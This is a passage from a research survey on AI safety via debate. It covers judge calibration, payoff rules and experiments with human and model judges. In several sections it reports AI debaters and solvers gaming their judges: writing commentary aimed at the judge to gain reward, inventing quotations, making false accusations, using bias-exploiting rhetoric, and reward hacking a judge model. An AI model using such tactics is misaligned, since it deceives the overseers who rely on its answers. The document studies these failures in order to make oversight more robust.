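Once the economists follow the ranking, an honest judge would favour the same side as the ranking rule, because a higher-ranked submission is evidence that the economist had more cases to choose from. If each economist submits a single case, a judge that paid out its honest credence would give the right side about 0.74 on average, compared with 0.80 under the ranking rule. Each economist would still do best by submitting its highest-ranked case.

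Until the debaters follow the ranking, though, a case's rank carries no information. An honest judge would stay at 0.5 whatever they submitted, so the debaters would have no reason to start following the ranking. This is a simpler form of Demski's early-training problem. Committing to the rule solves it by rewarding highly ranked cases from the beginning.

A judge does not always need to commit to a rule. Hörner and Onuchic prove that with one expert and one quack, in the best equilibrium the judge identifies the expert as often as under any rule announced in advance, and that a longer debate would not help. But their judge has to pick a winner. Suppose the true value lies between −1 and 1, and the judge's private indication of it can be off by up to 0.5. The judge can then rule out the quack's claim 58% of the time. In the remaining cases both claims are consistent with that indication,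 and the judge's honest credence is 0.5 for each speaker.

Paying debaters that credence would have the same effect as breaking every tie with a fair coin. The equilibrium would then no longer hold, because it requires the judge to favour the more extreme claim in a tie, with a probability of up to 83%. The judge can do this when it picks a winner, without ever choosing a speaker it thinks less likely to be the expert, but not when payoffs are linear in its honest credence.

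Debates with several turns also limit which rules a judge can enforce. As Heckett and Conitzer point out, the judge sees only the replies the debaters make, so it cannot reward a debater for how it would have answered an argument its opponent never raised.

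## How does miscalibration break the argument for honesty?

A calibrated judge gives true answers an average probability of at least one half. A miscalibrated judge can reward lying more than honesty, even if it usually picks the right side. The harm from an error depends on the payoff and on whether a debater can cause the error deliberately.

### Rare, confident mistakes

Suppose a judge assigns the true answer a probability of 0.6 in 90% of debates and 0.01 in the rest. The judge favors the true answer in 90% of debates, so the honest side's average verdict payoff is 0.9. Its average linear payoff is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.541, still higher than the liar's 0.459.

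The log-odds payoff reverses the result. In natural logarithms, the honest side gains ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in an ordinary debate and loses ln 99 = 4.595 when the judge makes a mistake. It averages 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so a debater would score higher by lying. The liar also does better under the log payoff, averaging −0.83 against −0.92 for the honest side.

The next table shows how often the judge must make such a mistake before lying becomes the better strategy, if the judge gives the truth a probability of 0.6 the rest of the time.

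| Credence in the truth when the judge is mistaken | Linear payoff | Log-odds payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.001 | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.0001 | 16.7% | 4.2% |

Under the linear payoff, the honest debater can lose at most 0.5 in a single debate relative to an even split, so once the judge is confidently wrong, more confidence makes little difference. Under the log-odds payoff, each tenfold increase in the judge's odds on the wrong answer lowers the honest debater's score by another 2.3. The verdict payoff doesn't depend on the judge's confidence, and lying is the better strategy only if the judge is wrong more than half the time.

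This judge is miscalibrated, because all the answers it rates at 1% are right, when only one in a hundred should be. Real judges also err in this direction. Michael and colleagues found that judges who gave probabilities between 90% and 100% were overconfident in every setting tested.

### Underconfidence

If the same judge becomes more cautious and divides all its log-odds by four, it still picks the same winners. But the honest side's average linear payoff falls to about 0.497, and lying becomes the better strategy.

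| Change to the judge's log-odds | Credence in 90% of debates | Credence in the other 10% | Average linear payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 4 | 0.835 | almost 0 | 0.752 |
| None | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.541 |
| Divided by 2 | 0.551 | 0.091 | 0.505 |
| Divided by 4 | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.497 |

Caution shrinks small leads proportionally more than large ones. Dividing the judge's log-odds by four cuts the honest side's usual lead from 0.10 to 0.025, but cuts its deficit in the mistaken debates only from 0.49 to 0.26. The mistakes therefore weigh more heavily in the average. If the judge divides by a large enough number, its credences differ from 0.5 in proportion to its original log-odds, so the linear payoff favours the same side as the log-odds payoff.

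Multiplying the log-odds has the opposite effect: it pushes every credence toward 0 or 1, so the linear payoff approaches the verdict payoff. In this example that helps the honest debater, who wins most verdicts. But suppose a judge gives the truth 0.4 in 60% of debates and 0.99 in the rest, for an average of 0.636. Multiplying that judge's log-odds by four lowers the average to 0.499. Overconfidence of the kind that Arnesen and colleagues found in their original judge can therefore help or hurt honest debaters, depending on how often the judge favors the truth.

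Underconfidence does less damage when it is the judge's only fault. The calibrated judge who reported 0.8 or 0.2 gave the truth an average probability of 0.68. Dividing that judge's log-odds by four lowers the 0.8 to 0.586 and the average to 0.551. The average stays above 0.5 because the judge still leans toward the more likely side, but the margin shrinks from 0.18 to 0.05.

The earlier limit on lying at an approximate equilibrium then rises from 5.6% to 19% of questions for a debater who could gain at most 0.01 by changing strategy.

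### Averages that hide errors

Some judges look perfectly calibrated until the debaters change how they argue. Suppose that in every debate, exactly one side quotes the source text, and the judge gives that side a 0.7 probability of being right. In half of the debates, the quoting side also explains why the passage supports its answer, and it is right 90% of the time. In the other half, it doesn't explain the passage and is right 50% of the time. The quoting side is right in 70% of all debates, so the judge looks calibrated.

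The honest side averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 over all these debates, with an average of 0.66 when the quotation is explained and 0.50 when it isn't. Since the judge trusts quotations equally whether or not they are explained, debaters gain nothing by explaining them. If training leads debaters to drop the explanations, the judge will still report 0.7 for a side that is right half the time, and the honest side will average 0.50. If liars become better at finding quotations that need no explanation, and the quoting side is right only 40% of the time, the honest side will average 0.46.

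Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured what can happen to a judge's calibration when a model trains against it with no opponent. Wang trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them with a judge model's estimated probability that their answer was correct. Wang calibrated these estimates on answers the models gave before training, then chose a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

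At that threshold, a judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 86% between training steps 101 and 150. On problems not used in training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

A larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, got worse by less, but it still gave a score of 0.82 to a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures and then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The experiment is evidence that calibration on old answers can fail under training pressure, but it does not show how quickly it would fail in a debate, where an opponent could easily point out an error like this.

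### Sensitivity to style

A judge may also respond to features such as length, fluency or a confident tone. Whether this puts the true answer at a disadvantage depends on who can exploit it.

Suppose a debater's style acts like independent evidence, and writing confidently doubles the odds of that debater's answer. The actual evidence favours the truth by 2 to 1, which gives the judge a credence of 0.67 in the true answer. If both debaters write confidently, the effects cancel and the judge stays at 0.67. If only the liar does, the judge ends at 0.50. If both do, but confidence multiplies the liar's odds by five while still only doubling the honest debater's, the judge ends at 0.44.

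The false side may benefit more because a liar can choose whichever falsehood makes the best story, while an honest debater has to defend what happened. Irving and colleagues worry about a related case, in which a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the judge still believes the convincing one after the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading. They suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it, but they add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

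Style can weaken the reward for honesty even when neither side benefits more on average. Suppose luck in phrasing multiplies the truth's odds by four in half the debates and divides them by four in the other half. If the judge starts at odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, it ends at 0.89 or 0.33, which averages 0.61. A payoff in log-odds would not change on average. A jury could reduce this loss if its members reacted differently to the same phrasing, but not if they shared tastes.

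Sometimes style favours a role instead of a side. Suppose that, in the game where a critic must attack a proposed answer, the evidence is 2 to 1 for a true answer and 2 to 1 against a false one, and the critic's style multiplies the critic's odds by some factor.

| Factor in the critic's favour | Credence left for a true answer | Credence left for a false answer | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
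| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The proposer always earns more with a true answer, but if the judge is biased enough, the proposer gains almost nothing by finding one. Kenton and colleagues' critic became dominant enough to cause this when it had no word limit. Even with a 150-word limit, critics started using bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. When the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

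### A judge with the wrong model of arguments

These errors can all be expressed as a mistaken model of how debates go when an answer is true and when it is false. For the true answer to a question and a transcript t, let

- P_T(t) be the actual probability that the debate produces t,
- Q_T(t) be the probability the judge's model gives to t if that answer is true, and
- Q_F(t) be the probability the judge's model gives to t if that answer is false.

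A judge who starts at even odds and follows this model will end with odds of Q_T(t)/Q_F(t) on the true answer. The honest side's average log-odds payoff is therefore the sum over all transcripts of P_T(t) log(Q_T(t)/Q_F(t)). Adding and subtracting log P_T(t) inside the sum splits it into

D(P_T‖Q_F) − D(P_T‖Q_T).

Here D(P‖Q) is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model Q fits the actual distribution P. The honest side has a positive average payoff if the judge's model of debates about true answers fits real debates about true answers better than its model of debates about false answers does. If the judge's model is right, Q_T equals P_T, so the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the one for a calibrated judge.

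Suppose the judge notices only which debater sounds surer, and believes that the honest debater sounds surer 80% of the time. It then gives odds of 4 to 1 that the surer-sounding debater is the honest one. Using base-2 logarithms, the honest debater's payoff is as follows.

| How often the honest side really sounds surer | D(P_T‖Q_F) | D(P_T‖Q_T) | Average log-odds payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 bits |
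| 60% | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 bits |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.40 bits |

In the second row, the judge is wrong about how honest debaters argue, but they still have the advantage. Liars gain the advantage once they sound surer than honest debaters more than half the time.

The second divergence has no upper limit, and it becomes very large if honest debaters sometimes do something the judge thinks they almost never do, such as admitting a serious weakness in their case. If the judge thinks one debate in ten is 99 times more likely to occur when the answer is false than when it is true, the honest side loses 0.1 × log₂ 99, or about 0.66 bits, on average from those debates alone. The confident mistakes in the first example have this effect.

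A judge can also assess each piece of evidence correctly and still have the wrong model. Kovařík and Carey's judge does this by ignoring how the debaters chose what to reveal. In the earlier example, when each side could present only two of the twelve pieces of evidence, the honest side's log-odds payoff was −4 bits.

They also suggest studying biased judges by giving the judge a mistaken starting belief and letting it update correctly from there. This adds the logarithm of the judge's starting odds on the true answer to the formula. A judge that starts with a credence of 0.2 in the true answer puts the honest side 2 bits behind, so debates that add 1.2 bits on average would leave that side at an average of −0.8 bits.

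The formula applies only to the log-odds payoff. The first example showed that the linear payoff can favour the truth when the log-odds payoff does not.

### How much error honesty can survive

For the linear payoff, a simple condition guarantees that honesty remains the better strategy. It involves a reference judge before whom the truth's value, V, is known. If the actual judge's credence differs from the reference judge's by at most δ on every transcript the debaters can reach, then the truth's value before the actual judge is between V − δ and V + δ.

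Debate with linear payoffs is a constant-sum game, so the honest debater has a strategy that earns at least V on average before the reference judge, whatever the opponent does. If the honest debater uses that strategy before the actual judge, the final credence in every debate is at most δ lower than the reference judge's would be, so the strategy earns at least V − δ on average. The liar has a strategy that limits the honest debater to at most V on average before the reference judge, and the same strategy limits the honest debater to at most V + δ before the actual judge.

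Honest argument therefore remains the best strategy if V − 1/2 is greater than δ. If V is 0.68, the judge can be off by any amount less than 0.18. If V is 0.55, an error of 0.1 on every transcript could lower the truth's value to 0.45. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires that no dishonest answer earn a higher reward at equilibrium. A developer relying on the margin V − 1/2 to meet this requirement would need it to exceed δ on every question, since debaters may learn to recognise the exceptions. If a question has several false answers, the truth needs that margin against each one.

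The condition is stricter than necessary. Errors in the truth's favour do no harm, and neither do errors on transcripts that can arise only if the honest debater argues badly. Larger errors are also tolerable if the liar cannot cause them. In the first example, the judge's mistakes lower the probability it gives the honest side by 0.59, but they happen in 10% of debates, so the average falls by only 0.059. If a liar learned to trigger them in more than about 17% of debates, lying would become the better strategy.

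Bounding the error in the judge's probability does not bound the error in the log-odds payoff. If the judge reports 0.01 where the reference judge would report 0.02, the probability is off by only 0.01, but the log-odds payoff is off by 0.70.

In some protocols, the guaranteed gap between what honest and dishonest provers earn is very small. In the protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an honest prover (the model that answers) can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if a suitable argument exists, where ρ is the argument's sensitivity to its smaller claims, as before, and d is the number of levels. The estimator, which assigns the probabilities, can keep the average earnings of a prover that is always wrong to roughly zero.

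With ρ at 4 and three levels, the difference is 1/256, or about 0.004. The reward from the human judge's answer in the last round has a weight of 1, so an error of δ could lower an honest prover's reward by δ and raise a dishonest prover's by the same amount. By the margin argument, the guarantee is safe only if the judge's errors are below about 0.002. The theorem avoids this problem by treating the judge's answers as the truth.

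### Why a low average error is not enough

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group the judge's reports by stated probability, find the gap in each group between that probability and how often the answers were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more reports.

This average is useful to someone who only reads the judge's probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, consider a person who uses a forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If the payoffs from any decision lie between 0 and 1, a person who treats the forecasts as correct loses, on average, at most twice the expected calibration error compared with the best possible use of the same forecasts. But debaters, unlike the weather, can respond to the judge's weaknesses, because they influence which transcripts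 the judge reads.

An average error of 0.01 could mean that the judge is off by 0.5 on 2% of transcripts and exactly right on the rest. A debater who learned to produce one of those transcripts every time could move the judge's credence by 0.5. Because V cannot exceed 1, that is enough to cancel any margin.

Errors can also cancel out across transcripts that the judge gives the same probability. The judge that gave 0.7 to both explained and unexplained quotations had an expected calibration error of zero, even though it was off by 0.2 on each kind.

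Errors can also cancel out during measurement, because researchers usually group reports into ranges called bins. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin that contains equal numbers of reports of 0.35 and 0.65, when the true rate for both is 0.5. The reports average 0.5, so the measured error is zero even though each report is off by 0.15. Narrower bins, such as the ten-point ones that Michael and colleagues used, reduce this effect but don't remove it. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that cancellation makes comparisons unreliable, because a lower measured error may reflect more cancellation rather than better calibration.

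But a high error does not always harm honest debaters. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster who faces two equally common cases, one where the answer is always yes and one where it is always no. Reporting 0.5 for both gives an error of zero. Reporting 0.51 for the first and 0.49 for the second gives an error of 0.49, because the forecaster now separates the cases but is barely confident about either, even though both are certain. In a debate, a judge who reported 0.51 and 0.49 would have a much higher error than one who always reported 0.5, but would give true answers an average probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50.

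One alternative is smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly. Both of these judges would have a low error by this measure. But the measure is an average over the cases in a fixed population, so a low value cannot rule out large errors on rare transcripts that a debater might learn to produce.

### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which a forecaster must be calibrated within each of many groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent unfair predictions about people. In the paper's example, a lender predicts who will repay a mortgage. If few members of a disadvantaged community repay, the lender could give everyone there the same low probability. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole,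 but it would turn away the members who are likely to repay.

The judge in the quotation example makes the same mistake. If explained and unexplained quotations were separate groups, a multicalibrated judge would have to report 0.9 for explained quotations and 0.5 for unexplained ones. Unexplained quotations would then give a debater no advantage.

A forecaster can't learn to be calibrated on every possible group from a limited sample, because that would require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead require calibration on every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of computations can identify, such as all combinations of four attributes. These groups may overlap. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a group where the predictions are miscalibrated and corrects them.

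The number of groups can be very large, because in the paper's simplest analysis the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the examples needed. Small groups require many more examples. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the number needed by 64, although the paper later improves on this bound. A debater might discover a rare tactic, and the debates that used it would form a very small group until training made the tactic common.

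Prover-estimator debate uses a closely related idea. The estimator does not have to know whether each claim is true, as long as the prover cannot, on average over questions, tell the estimator's probabilities apart from the truth. The estimator can achieve this by using more computation than the prover, but the published bound on that computation grows about eightfold for each extra claim the prover makes at a step.

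Multicalibration can also keep a judge calibrated when training changes which transcripts are common. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier result that uses weighted groups, in which some cases count for more than others. A forecaster stays calibrated after such a change if one of its groups weights each case by how much more or less common it has become. If debaters stop explaining their quotations, explained ones get a weight of 0 and unexplained ones a weight of 2, so a judge that already treated the two as separate groups would stay calibrated. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives an approximate version, in which the judge's error grows with the distance between the true weights and the closest ones its groups can represent.

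These results assume that a given transcript remains equally good evidence after training, but debaters can change that too. Suppose the side that explained its quotation was right 90% of the time only because liars had not yet learned to write convincing explanations. Once they learn, that side might be right only 40% of the time. A judge that still reported 0.9 for it would give the honest side an average of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The cruder judge that reported 0.7 for every quotation would have given it 0.46.

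Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to changes of this kind by letting the groups depend on the correct answer as well as the input. The guarantee is weaker. In each situation the groups cover, no fixed rule for adjusting the forecaster's probabilities would improve them much, but they could still be uninformative even after the best adjustment. A developer would also have to choose groups that cover each situation in advance, which requires anticipating how debaters will learn to argue. If the developer adds more groups to be safe, there may be no informative forecaster that satisfies all of them.

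## How well do real judges meet these conditions?

Honest argument is the best strategy under the linear payoff if the judge's final probability for the true answer averages more than one half, and stays above it as the debaters improve. Most experiments instead measure how often the judge picks the right answer. A judge can pick well and still reward liars, as the judge with rare, confident mistakes did under the log-odds payoff. But some studies also published enough about their judges' stated probabilities to show roughly the payoffs honest debaters received.

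### Human judges with no prior opinion

In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates on its debate team, to debate and judge questions about stories in the QuALITY dataset. The judge had not read the story and saw only the passages the debaters quoted. In 91% of debates, the judge began with credences between 45% and 55%, so the final credences came almost entirely from what the debaters said.

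The judge stated new probabilities after every round and chose whether to continue. Each extra round lowered the judge's log score by 0.05. The debaters' log payoff had no such penalty. A penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. The scores determined places on a leaderboard, but not the judges' pay.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Expected calibration error |
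|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Some questions had arguable or mistaken answers, so even a perfect judge might have reached only about 92.5% accuracy. Judges of human debates tended to be underconfident when they were less than 90% sure and overconfident above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

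We can estimate the honest debaters' payoffs from the judges' scores, which averaged −0.89 in human debates. The debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so without the length penalty the average score would have been between −0.81 and −0.75, which is also the honest debaters' average log payoff. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so the judges' average credence in the true answer was at least 2 to the power −0.81, or 0.57. Their average credence in the false answer was therefore at most 0.43, so the liars' average log payoff was at most −1.22. Honest debaters had higher average payoffs than liars under the linear, log and log-odds rules.

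Better calibration would have increased their lead under the log payoff. Any calibrated judge who is right 84% of the time averages at least −0.63, which is the score for reporting 84% after every debate. The judges in human consultancy lost much more. They were right 74% of the time, but even without the length penalty they averaged about −1.04 or worse, which is lower than the −1 they would have scored by always staying at 50%.

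Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict, and sometimes found several in one debate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, judges had overlooked a clear argument. In a third, judges had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the argument that had just persuaded them. Rhetoric and style misled judges in only 8%.

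Most of these problems look fixable, but 0.57 doesn't estimate truth's value, V, because V assumes that both sides argue as well as they can. Liars might also improve with practice. The GPT-4 results show that a weak liar can make a judge look more accurate. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

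The judges also learned the correct answer after every debate, which gave them a chance to correct their habits. Judges would not get this feedback on questions that have no answer key.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

People often have opinions about the questions that matter most to them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate still helps people with existing views judge factual claims about COVID-19. About half the judges held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptical of vaccines and masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

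| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

The Brier score here is the average squared error, so lower is better. A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. The judges began slightly worse than that, and debate improved their score slightly. After debate, they would have improved their score to 0.21 by reporting 70% confidence every time, so poor calibration was still hurting their score, especially when they were more than 80% confident.

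Most of the harm from consultancy occurred when a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judges still had the right answer at the end.

The choice of judges favours debate in the comparison with consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. Their improvement from before to after a debate is better evidence because it compares the same people, but it may overstate what less careful judges would gain.

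The confidence ratings are hard to use as rewards because some judges were probably reporting how strongly they felt rather than the probability that their answer was right. Judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the study's "low" group contained ratings from 0 to 40. With only two possible answers, a judge who thinks their chosen answer is 30% likely should have chosen the other one. If a designer put a rating of 30 straight into the linear payoff, the debater who won the verdict would receive 0.3 and the loser 0.7.

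Carro and colleagues tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their advantage over the judge was general ability, rather than a hidden text to quote from, which Michael and colleagues' debaters had.

When people judged alone, debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. People who were very confident after a debate were right more often than less confident people, so their confidence was somewhat informative. People who began with little confidence gained the most.

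An accuracy of 57.6% leaves honest debaters a narrow margin. A calibrated judge with this accuracy must give the true answer an average credence between 0.51 and 0.58. The average is 0.51 if the judge reports 57.6% confidence after every debate, and 0.58 if it is certain in some debates and undecided in the rest. If the truth's value were in this range, the earlier condition would guarantee honesty only if the judge's error were below a limit somewhere between 0.01 and 0.08, and real judges' errors could easily be larger.

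### Arguments written to exploit bias

Rhetoric explained few of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates, but their debaters weren't instructed to exploit particular biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied debates in which one side was. One language model argued that the real culprit in a detective story was guilty, and another argued that an innocent suspect was guilty. Both could use only facts from the story.

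The researchers then had one side's arguments rewritten to appeal to one of four tendencies. People may give too much weight to what they hear first, prefer longer arguments, overlook logical fallacies, or trust technical-sounding language. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

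On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tendencies ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, since only a fraction of the participants saw each kind.

With a shift of this size, an honest side that would normally win 55% of verdicts would win only about 46% if the liar alone used these tactics. If both sides used them and benefited equally, the effects would cancel. The main analysis does not show whether they benefit equally, because it estimates a single effect for honest and dishonest debaters together.

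Liu and colleagues also showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6-point figure was therefore measured on rhetoric that had already worked on a model judge, and ordinary attempts at the same tactics might have less effect. The selected arguments may be more relevant to training, because training against a model judge also reinforces whatever moves that judge.

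However, the researchers kept the opponent's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so nobody answered the rewritten arguments or pointed out the manipulation. Rebuttal is the main protection that debate is supposed to offer, and a live opponent might have reduced the effect. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, although the first group may simply have been more careful readers.

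Participants were also more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order in every version. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of them, and those two may just have been easier.

### When checking facts makes a judge worse

Language models are also poorly calibrated as judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes them as systematically more confident than their accuracy justifies, and Arnesen and colleagues found the same with their judge before they fine-tuned it.

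Debate does not help every judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% when the model had no instructions about what to believe beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results on programming problems and visual puzzles, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Criticism helped the judge separate correct from incorrect solutions in three of the five combinations tested and made no difference in the other two. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of that work, criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling which solutions were correct.

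A judge might do better if it could check some of the debaters' claims. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, debated questions about invented continents. The debaters could read a page describing the continent, but the judge could not. The judge could choose a few factual claims from the transcript and ask another copy of the model whether the page supported them. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not addressed".

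The following table shows how often the lying debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates.

| Claims the judge could check | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. The larger judge made no mistakes in a smaller set of 39 debates where it could check 20 claims.

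A calibrated judge would not get worse on average. Suppose its credence in one answer is 0.8 and it is about to check a claim. The check has a 75% chance of raising its credence to 0.9 and a 25% chance of lowering it to 0.5, which averages to 0.8. The average must equal the current credence, because if the judge expected the check to raise its credence on average, it should already have been more confident.

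The check therefore spreads out the judge's credence without changing its average. Without the check, the true answer receives an average credence of 0.68, as in the earlier examples. With it, the average is 0.82 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, or 0.74 overall. The increase follows from the earlier result about variance, since a wider spread means a higher variance. The check also cannot lower the judge's expected score under any proper scoring rule. It cannot lower the judge's accuracy either, because the judge changes its verdict only when the evidence makes the other answer more likely.

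The argument assumes that the check does not change what the debaters say. This was true in the experiment, which used the same transcripts for every number of checks, so the judges must have misread the answers they received.

In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, it checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and was told "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the page said that a penalty had been paid without dispute. The page said it had been paid but did not mention whether anyone disputed it. The right reply was "not addressed", but the model answered "no". The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the liar, then treated the confirmation as support for the liar's answer.

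The first mistake can change a verdict. Suppose the model answers "no" to 30% of honest debaters' claims and 60% of liars' claims. A "no" is then 2-to-1 evidence that the speaker is lying, so a judge that was 90% sure the speaker was honest should drop to 82%. If it treats the "no" as 20-to-1 evidence instead, it drops to 31% and changes its verdict. A judge that is well calibrated on debates can still make this error, because it also has to know how reliable the checking tool is.

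Training debaters with such a tool could make the problem worse. If the judge kept rewarding a liar when its true but irrelevant claims checked out, the liar would have a reason to include more of them.

### Training against a frozen judge

None of the AI debaters in these experiments had trained against the judge that assessed them. Kenton and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which they trained one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whose weights stayed fixed, decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. When asked to solve the problems itself, the judge correctly answered 67% of the ones held out from training.

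The solver and the critic each received a reward equal to their share of the judge's eight votes. The researchers compared this method with training the solver on the votes without a critic, and with training it on the correct answers.

| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read a criticism | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

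The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. This gain of two percentage points is modest, but a larger difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answers were correct. Accuracy stayed near its peak when a critic was used. This matters most on questions without an answer key, because a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

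Without a critic, the solver increasingly wrote commentary aimed at influencing the judge instead of doing mathematics. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained such commentary. The judge also became less careful, and its assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A solver that faced a critic did not develop the same habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

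The critic needed restraining too. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in early runs where the critic had no word limit. They solved this by penalising criticisms longer than a set limit, which was never more than 150 words, though a critic may need more space than that to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of training will usually end with a debater exploiting the judge unless the designers restrict the players in some way.

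The critic was slow to learn to convince the judge of the true verdict, but it easily learned to tell whether a solution was right when the researchers trained it to do only that. It could therefore recognise errors but had trouble writing arguments the judge would accept. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its votes were too noisy. Either would be a problem for the argument for honesty, which assumes that the judge recognises a sound refutation.

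When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, its verdicts deteriorated sooner, even with a critic. Letting the solver reply to the criticism made up for much of the damage, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. But the replies were not good examples of honest debate, since the solver relied on emphatic formatting and accusations against the critic.

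Training the critic also appears to have mattered. In preliminary runs, results with a fixed critic were no better than with no critic. This is some evidence that the critic has to adapt as the solver changes.

All these results come from problems with a definite answer, and the researchers caution that on subjective questions a judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive writing. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself even after the critic found a flaw, which takes away some of the help that criticism is supposed to provide.

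### Learning from a judge who rejects correct answers

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one by Wells and colleagues (2026), which had a more surprising result. One copy of an open model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic learned to condemn every proposal in strong language, even correct ones, and the judge rejected more and more correct proposals, but the proposals still became more accurate.

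Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of these problems, and suggest that this is why the experimenters limited how much it could reason. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. But there is also a simple reason a proposer can learn from a judge this biased.

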